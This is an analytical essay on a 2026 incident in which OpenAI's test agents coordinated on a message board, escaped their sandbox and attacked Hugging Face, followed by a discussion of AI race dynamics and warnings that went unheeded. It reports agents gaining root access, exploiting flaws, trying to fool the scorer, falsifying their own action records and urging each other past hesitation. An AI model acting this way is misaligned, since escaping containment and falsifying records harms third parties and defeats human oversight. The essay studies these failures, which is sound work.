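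METR later counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task without solving it. They concluded from a published paper about the test that the scoring software would check whether they had found the answer properly. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could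 fool it. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the agents could have submitted theirs and received full marks.

The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop private data from leaving. A company that tests whether an agent respects limits when working alone could therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold when agents work in a group.

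At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the examples METR found were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Even so, responders rely on such records to reconstruct what happened.

These figures are less certain than they look, because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR also found it hard to tell how much the cooperation had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. How OpenAI detected and responded to the attack was outside the agreed scope, so METR's work does little to explain why the staff decided as they did.

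### Warnings that were already public

METR had published a more general warning on 19 May, a week after the first note. Its Frontier Risk Report, which METR cites in the later investigation, found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. The July agents did both on tasks that were often impossible.

KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and send word once it was out. Mythos did so, and then went further than the researcher had asked. KQED also reports that on 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model. That model's sandbox, too, had no route to the internet except an internal service for fetching software packages. Outsiders learned of this escape too late for it to warn them. Its value as a warning inside OpenAI would have depended on when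 staff found out and whether they told the people running ExploitGym.

The public warnings were strategic, indicating that capable agents might escape from tests but not where or when. OpenAI's internal signals were much more specific. The late-May observation revealed the route, and the 27 June alert identified both the route and the test. Washington had no signals this specific before Pearl Harbor. OpenAI had no sign that Hugging Face would be the main victim, but it did not need to know that to stop the test.

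### Why nobody stopped the tests

OpenAI puts much of its emphasis on how the threat has changed. It writes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "require continuous human direction", proceed in a straight line or are limited by the attention of individual human attackers. It also writes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". OpenAI addresses this advice to every organisation and is less direct about which of these assumptions its own staff had made.

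There is decent evidence that the threat model omitted cooperating agents. Communication between agents does not appear among the risks that the network controls addressed, and the July repair did not prevent it. But this omission cannot be the whole explanation, because the responders of 27 June had identified the message board. The sandbox may also have been too weak for agents working alone. OpenAI describes one agent that, on 9 July, independently gained full administrator ("root") access to the virtual machine hosting its sandbox and then got past the network controls to the internet.

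Divided knowledge explains the events of July better. One team saw the board in May, the on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders who handled the outage apparently knew of neither observation. This could happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety incident and security incident, and that it will define which teams must respond. But the on-call staff had most of the important facts on 27 June and still let the run continue, so better communication alone might not have changed that decision.

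California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, offers a simpler explanation. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Some of the lapses look ordinary. Many agents shared one set of login details, the company had not extended its monitoring to these tests, and on 19 July agents exploited a publicly known flaw in one of its machines. But the agents also used several previously unknown flaws, which routine patching would not have fixed. Ordinary lapses can account for how the agents got out in May, but they explain less well why staff who had seen them get out restarted the tests on 7 July.

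Pressure to keep the evaluations running would explain the restart, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents two days after discovering that someone had taken administrator control of the service those agents used. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. But nobody has published a message in which a manager worried about delay. Staff also took Artifactory down and paused some evaluations on 5 July, which they would have been reluctant to do under strong pressure to continue. And because ExploitGym is itself a safety measure, a conscientious employee might have wanted it back quickly.

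The remaining possibility is that the signals only look clear in hindsight. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on this. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI comes closer to admitting fault in the blog post, where it writes that the signals "should have" done so and adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

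It is fair to say that the first notes in May look like warnings only in hindsight, since they would have meant little to anyone who found them. That defence is weaker for 27 June, and weaker still for 5 July, when responders had found an unauthorised account with administrator powers. Smalley reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If nearly all of those cases ended harmlessly, the June alert may have looked routine.

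Even then, stopping the run could have been the right choice. If one in 80 such cases led to a break-in at another company, pausing every time would be worthwhile as long as a break-in was more than 80 times as bad as a pause. A pause might delay a team by a few days. The break-in led OpenAI to shut down a family of research models and delay its largest training runs. It also resulted in a lawsuit and may have harmed Hugging Face.

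The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations, that staff had no settled idea of agents as a group that could cooperate to attack its surroundings, and that the people who had seen pieces of this behaviour did not work together. This account is weakest on the decision of 27 June, because explaining it depends on what a few on-call employees were thinking, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

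### Records that would separate the explanations

Internal documents could probably settle much of this. State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August asking it to preserve all materials about the intrusion. California alleges that the company later answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

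| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| What the late-May team wrote, and to whom | Whether its members saw a bug or a danger, and whether they tried to warn anyone |
| On-call notes from 27 June | Whether staff thought the activity was harmless, lacked the authority to stop it or worried about delay |
| The approval to restart on 7 July | Who made the decision, what they knew about the message board and whether a deadline depended on the results |
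| Reviews of the sandbox from before May | Whether anyone had considered that agents might share information |
| Every similar alert from the first half of 2026 | How often the same signs came to nothing |

The last of these would be the most useful for judging the effect of hindsight, but companies are least likely to publish it because they would have to disclose all their false alarms and near misses. One could also show security staff at other companies the June alert, without the outcome, and ask whether they would stop the run. Their answers would not be perfectly independent, because the incident is now famous, but an altered version of the case might work.

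Forlini (2026) also notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR says the instructions made clear that the agents should use only one specified flaw to attack their target, which counts against the idea that the agents were simply following orders. The full wording would still help outsiders judge whether OpenAI had relied on the agents to infer other limits, such as leaving the package store alone.

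### Whether other companies made the same assumption

OpenAI defends itself partly by arguing that California's suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to a spokesman quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

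These disclosures suggest that all three companies underestimated what a model might do to outsiders before its release, and so shared a broad assumption that testing was fairly safe. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic and Meta also overlooked cooperation between agents.

Companies that train the same general kind of model and reward it for finishing difficult tasks will probably run into the same misbehaviour at about the same time, even if their staff expect quite different things. To find out whether the companies shared an assumption, an investigator would need to compare what each had written about the dangers of testing before its first incident.

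## Assumptions about competitors

A company deciding whether to delay a model has to guess what its competitors will do in the meantime. A delay looks damaging to the company if they will press on, but much less so if they will wait too. Companies can test their own models, but they know much less about a rival's models and even less about its intentions, so they have to rely on assumptions.

One common error is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks and acts like oneself. Managers who would never release a model without months of testing may assume that no competitor would either, and be unprepared when one does. Mirror-imaging can also lead a company to skip tests, if its managers would spend everything they had to be first and wrongly assume that competitors are just as determined.

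A company can more easily discover that it has underrated a rival than that it has overrated one, because the rival eventually releases something. A company that overrates its rivals may never discover the mistake, because when it finishes first, its managers conclude that they were right to hurry.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes two times when American experts raced against an opponent who was not racing. It relies mainly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation.

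In 1939 Leo Szilárd and other physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the physicists saw no reason to expect them to fall behind. President Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and at its peak it took 0.4% of American GDP in a year. In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a similar effort. Their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other armaments needed the materials and workers. The Allied scientists thought a bomb was worth an enormous effort and assumed that the German government would agree.

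The letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 asked mainly for contact between the government and physicists, help with funding experiments, and a supply of uranium. This was much less than the Manhattan Project, which Belfield treats the letter as calling for. The early fear of a German bomb was also reasonable, since Roosevelt gave his approval eight months before Germany decided not to build one. What happened later is harder to defend. By the end of 1944 it was evident that Germany had abandoned its project, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos because he no longer had a reason to be there, but very few of his colleagues did the same.

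The second case began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, fifteen months before the United States did. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps sooner. The United States hurried to close this "missile gap". According to Ellsberg, a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

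Belfield dates this estimate to June 1961. The declassified estimates show that the sharp reduction, to between 10 and 25 launchers, came in September. Ellsberg's figure of four may have been the number at confirmed sites. Either figure was far too low for the surprise attack that American planners feared.

Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, because a government with that aim would have built missiles as fast as it could in the few years when such a strike might have worked. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he was bluffing. AI companies also have reasons to look stronger than they are, since they need investors and recruits. A company that exaggerates its next model to raise money could frighten a competitor into cutting its tests.

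Wartime secrecy and Khrushchev's bluff would have misled even analysts who made no assumptions, so neither case is pure mirror-imaging. The Soviet biological weapons programme, as Belfield describes it, is a clearer example. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and it destroyed them. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they violated the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

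Belfield chose these cases as cautionary tales, so they can't show how often experts overrate a rival. American officials made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. With a great deal of help from espionage, the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

### What was surprising about DeepSeek

AI companies faced a similar test when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

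Before DeepSeek released R1, the United States appeared comfortably ahead, according to LawAI. It had at least four companies at the frontier, and no Chinese company seemed able to match them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in May 2024 that the American lead was probably two or three years. R1 then matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. President Trump called it a "wake-up call", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

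The surprise could have been about ability, cost or publicity. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, so anyone who expected a lag of years was wrong about ability. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that people who had not followed the field misread this number, because the cost of a given level of ability had been falling for some time. In an essay that January, he wrote that V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older.

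Publicity probably explains much of the panic. DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost a month earlier, but there was little public alarm until late January, when R1 was out and DeepSeek's free app became popular.

If Amodei is right, the leading companies were much less surprised than the public. But he said so afterwards, when any competitor would want to appear unsurprised, and he was using the episode to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Predictions that company staff wrote in November 2024 about the best Chinese model of January 2025 would be much better evidence, but no company has published any.

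How serious the surprise was also depends on what a company's plan assumed. R1 was at most a little early for a company that expected Chinese competitors to stay a few months behind, but it was a strategic surprise for anyone who expected a shortage of advanced chips to keep them away from the frontier. In a later paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic still calls computing power the most important ingredient and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it. DeepSeek did not disprove this, because a company that does well with few chips might do better with many. But a plan that relies on an advantage in chips needs to allow for rivals finding another way to catch up.

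### Distillation and the rival who copies

Another way is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company might ask a leading model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers.

American companies have taken different public positions on distillation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A company could consistently support both positions, since the letter concerns legitimate uses and Anthropic was objecting to abuse.

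Forecasts of a rival's progress depend on how much it relies on distilling other companies' models. Suppose American companies pause while a Chinese company is eight months behind. If the Chinese company does its own research as fast as they did, it will catch up in eight months and then take the lead. If it depends entirely on distillation, it may catch up with the last public American model, but then it will have nothing better to copy. For this reason *America First*, a commentary on a slowdown, suggests that coordination among American companies alone might slow the frontier and keep their lead. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

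Distillation could also become an excuse for underrating Chinese companies. If analysts attribute every good Chinese model to copying, no Chinese model can change their minds. The Soviet Union built its atomic bomb with the help of espionage, but eight years later it tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did.

### Competitors in the safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written beliefs about competitors into their safety rules. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective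 level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

The reasoning behind the clause works best for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less. The reasoning doesn't work for agents that escape during testing, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less dangerous. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would do just as much damage.

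The clause could also let one careless company lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10 and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards of strength 4. Each of the three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

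Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including in response to less careful competitors, but many readers had understood the commitment to pause as unconditional.

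The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes three promises that depend on competitors.

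| What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed |
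| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here refers to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has told investors it may soon meet that threshold, so these promises could soon matter.

Suppose that a competitor is close behind and nobody outside it knows how careful it is. Neither promise to delay applies, because each requires good evidence about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this evidence and will have to use its judgment. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. But managers who want to continue have little reason to look for evidence that would oblige the company to delay. The United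 States was in a similar position in 1958, when it had no clear evidence that the Soviet Union was not building hundreds of missiles.

Anthropic based the change on a forecast. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

### When the belief makes itself true

Many people in the industry believe that no company can slow down alone. Whether they are right depends on what each company gains or loses under each combination of choices. In this table, companies A and B each choose to slow down or to race, and higher numbers are better for that company.

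| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 points instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both companies race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry in those terms. With these numbers the belief is correct, and trust between the companies would not help. A government could change the outcome by penalizing each company more than 1 point for racing.

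Suppose instead that a company racing alone gets only 2, because a serious accident would hurt it too and customers would trust it less. Each company would then rather slow down if it were sure the other would. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will slow down, slowing gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is better for A if *p* is more than one half.

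If A puts the chance that B will slow down at 40%, it expects 1.2 points from slowing and 1.4 from racing, so it races. If B is equally pessimistic, it races too. Both would have slowed down if they had put the chance at 60%, so the belief that no company can slow down alone is self-fulfilling in this version. Each company sees the other racing and concludes that it was right.

In a third version, a company benefits from slowing down even if its competitor races. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument on a small scale in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI companies greatly underinvest in safety and that moving resources into it would help a company's own business because people would adopt and buy more AI. But this is an argument for changing priorities within a company, and a long pause would cost the company far more.

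Nobody has measured these payoffs, so calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma assumes what they are. Mirror-imaging reinforces that assumption, because managers who would exploit a competitor's pause will expect the competitor to exploit theirs.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

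More than 1,200 people signed the statement within about a day, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose later essay also called for voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn figures for company size. These percentages are too small to show what most employees think, but the signatories include many of the people who make the plans.

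The statement is good evidence that leaders of competing companies share the belief, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because they may all have learned it from each other. It also shows that some people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would like the option of slowing down, so anyone who had assumed that these companies were determined to race should raise their estimate of *p*. The statement gives no such reason to think better of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and which Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing from the signatories. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that when Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower progress, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours. Trent, who considers Amodei's plan a way to protect Anthropic's market position, would not be impressed by this,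 because a company can agree without giving anything up, and one that intends to race would also like its competitors to slow down.

Some critics think the signatories asked for too little, or asked the wrong people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will probably collapse, and writes that someone would close such a bridge immediately. A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that letters from employees work when they put pressure on the employees' managers, but this one was addressed to Washington.

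Companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

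So a company can slow down without an agreement, though perhaps not for long. If the time horizon of a competitor's models keeps doubling every four months, it will grow by a factor of about 1.3 during a six-week delay and 2.8 during a six-month delay. Anthropic's delay is also a poor test so far, because it began only recently and nobody knows yet whether customers will leave or competitors will follow.

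### The case that the belief is correct

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. DeepSeek gives this worry some support. If a Chinese company can match an American model within months, an American company that paused for a year could lose its lead, unless the Chinese company depends heavily on distilling American models.

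A slowdown is harder to achieve with more competitors. Suppose a company has four rivals, each 80% likely to slow down, and the slowdown fails if any one of them keeps racing. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four slow down is only 41%. The company could reasonably expect the slowdown to fail even if it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

Slowdowns are also hard to verify. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that computing resources and research around the world are much harder to track than nuclear facilities. The United States eventually corrected its estimate of Soviet missiles because it could photograph launch sites from space. A photograph of a data centre shows its rough size, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

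Companies also have financial reasons not to pause. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A company that paused for long might lose investors and researchers to its competitors, perhaps permanently. If so, Anthropic's fear that careful companies would lose their influence is reasonable, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather continue.

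These arguments are strongest against a long pause by one company. They are much weaker against a short delay to fix a known fault, or against a trial in which a company slows down for a month, watches its competitors and resumes if none of them follow. The company would lose fairly little in such a trial, and it could observe how its rivals respond instead of guessing. The trial would work better if outsiders could confirm that the company had slowed down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's, who might be able to do this. But a company in California would still have no comparable way to check on one in China.

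## How disagreement fails to change decisions

After an accident, investigators usually find that someone inside the organisation had doubts. Those doubts can fail to change a decision in three ways. The doubter may keep quiet, the warning may not reach anyone who can act on it, or leaders may understand the warning and carry on anyway.

Most research on the subject comes from governments, NASA and aircraft makers. The evidence from AI companies is mainly resignations, anonymous interviews and official replies, all from people with a position to defend.

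### Keeping quiet

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to describe members of a close-knit group wanting agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. But he had written to Kennedy opposing the plan, so even in this case the president had heard some dissent.

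In Janis's full model, a close-knit group is most at risk of deciding badly when it is cut off from outsiders, under stress and led by someone who states a preference early. Members then censor themselves, put pressure on doubters and believe everyone agrees, so they examine too few options.

Experiments give this full model only weak support. In 1977 Matie Flowers varied how close-knit groups were and how their leaders behaved. Groups whose leaders pushed their own solution early proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts. Closeness made no clear difference, although Janis had considered it the main cause. Laboratory groups of near-strangers are a poor substitute for a cabinet, but this evidence suggests that a chief executive who opens a meeting by announcing the launch date is a bigger worry than a team whose members like each other.

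People can also stay silent because nobody else has spoken. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this in 1978, using riots as an example. Six engineers in a launch meeting might have doubts. One will speak regardless, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, so all six end up speaking. If the first engineer is off sick, none of the other five says anything, although their doubts haven't changed.

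Fear of losing money can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual.

That change did not affect what current staff could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks. Miles Brundage, another safety researcher, said limits on publishing were one reason he left, according to Obsolete.

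Dismissals can also discourage others from objecting, even when the reason is disputed. In February 2026, CNN (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague and not because of any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Colleagues who know only that she objected and was then fired may still become more careful about what they say.

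### Messages that stop on the way

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

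Thiokol's engineers had objected to launching Challenger, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know Thiokol had first advised against it. The managers on the call with Thiokol considered the matter settled at their level and did not report it to their superiors.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it.

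The way people present evidence can also weaken it. The discussion that night focused on flights that had returned with damaged O-rings. Some had launched in warm weather and some in cold, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later added the flights with no damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody showed that comparison to the people making the decision.

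Vaughan also explains why the engineers had such a hard case to make. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance," in which people gradually come to accept departures from their own safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. Engineers at first had to show that a launch was safe, but by January 1986 those who wanted to delay had to show that it was unsafe.

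OpenAI's response to its agents in 2026 is a good example of structural secrecy, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that on-call staff had identified in June.

One remedy is to put safety staff closer to the people who build and launch models. OpenAI told WIRED that it wants to integrate its safety work with model development and give it an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Warnings then pass through fewer people before they reach decision-makers, but the change may also put safety staff under the same managers and deadlines as everyone else. NASA had a similar arrangement, in which safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch.

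### Leaders who hear and carry on

A former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, writing in The Cipher Brief, uses the term "warning paradox" for correct warnings that do not lead to preventive action. Despite accurate American warnings about Ukraine in 2022, governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and sent most of their weapons only after Russia had invaded.

The officer blames this partly on leaders who do not know how to turn a probability into a decision, and partly on organisations that make nobody responsible for doing so. Leaders also take the blame alone if they act on a false alarm, but share it with colleagues and predecessors if they ignore a true one.

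An executive can understand a warning and still not act on it when the company has more to lose from ignoring it than the executive does. Suppose that if a launch is delayed for a false alarm, the company loses 1 unit and the executive who ordered the delay loses 1 unit of reputation. If a true warning is ignored, the company loses 10 units, but the executive loses only 2 because others share the blame. The company should delay whenever the warning has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true, or about 9%. An executive who considers only personal losses will wait until the chance exceeds one in three, and so will not act on warnings with a 9% to 33% chance of being true.

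The officer's counterexample is a corporate intelligence team that the officer led. Its company moved people out of the region before the invasion. The comparison favors the company, since moving staff is far easier than imposing sanctions or arming a country at risk of invasion. But it suggests that AI companies will act on warnings more readily when the precaution is easy, such as repairing a sandbox, than when it means delaying a flagship model.

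### Four mechanisms from earlier disasters

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's ideas to frontier AI companies. It examines *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It draws four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and argues that all four are now at work in AI development.

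| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Proposed link to AI | Support for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Competition forces people who urge caution to prove their case | Good evidence of competition. The shift in the burden of proof rests mainly on theory and analogy |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Each release without a disaster makes stricter standards harder to defend | Evidence that tests miss dangerous behaviour. The effect on standards is an analogy |
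| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, information about faults did not reach people who could act on it | Safety concerns may not reach those who decide on releases | Mainly public resignations, which fit other explanations |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety work that a regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Direct evidence of self-regulation, but weak evidence that oversight was once stronger |

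The claim about the burden of proof matters because it describes the change that made the *Challenger* engineers' task so hard. Three of the four works that Barkett and colleagues cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, before Anthropic existed, so they cannot show how today's companies decide on launches. To check the claim, a researcher would need launch records that show who had to prove what.

The resignations are also weak evidence for structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues cite Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who left in May 2024 and accused the company of putting products ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). But Leike was an executive, with better access to the leadership than most staff. His complaint sounds more like a case of leaders hearing a concern and carrying on anyway.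 The missed message-board report of 2026 supports the claim much better, although Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident mainly as evidence that agents had escaped containment.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy has limits. They chose disasters that investigators had documented well, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. Engineers can inspect an O-ring, but they often can't tell whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a fault. AI companies are also much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness does not protect a company whose structure stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify.

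It also proposes that researchers distinguish drift from learning by collecting every revision of the companies' safety frameworks and noting what came before each one. The rules should change after new safety findings if companies are learning, and loosen after moves by competitors if they are drifting.

The few cases so far are mixed. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it referred to competitors, which looks like drift. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face attack, which looks like learning. Timing alone will not show whether a revision is drift or learning, because in 2026 a competitor released something important almost every month, so almost any revision will follow such a release. Researchers would need to decide in advance which events count, and judge whether each change loosened or tightened the rules without knowing its date.

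### The resignations and warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares there vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

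Giving up the Anthropic shares makes Coxon seem more sincere, but four months is a short time to judge a company. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what pressure to race would make it do later, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

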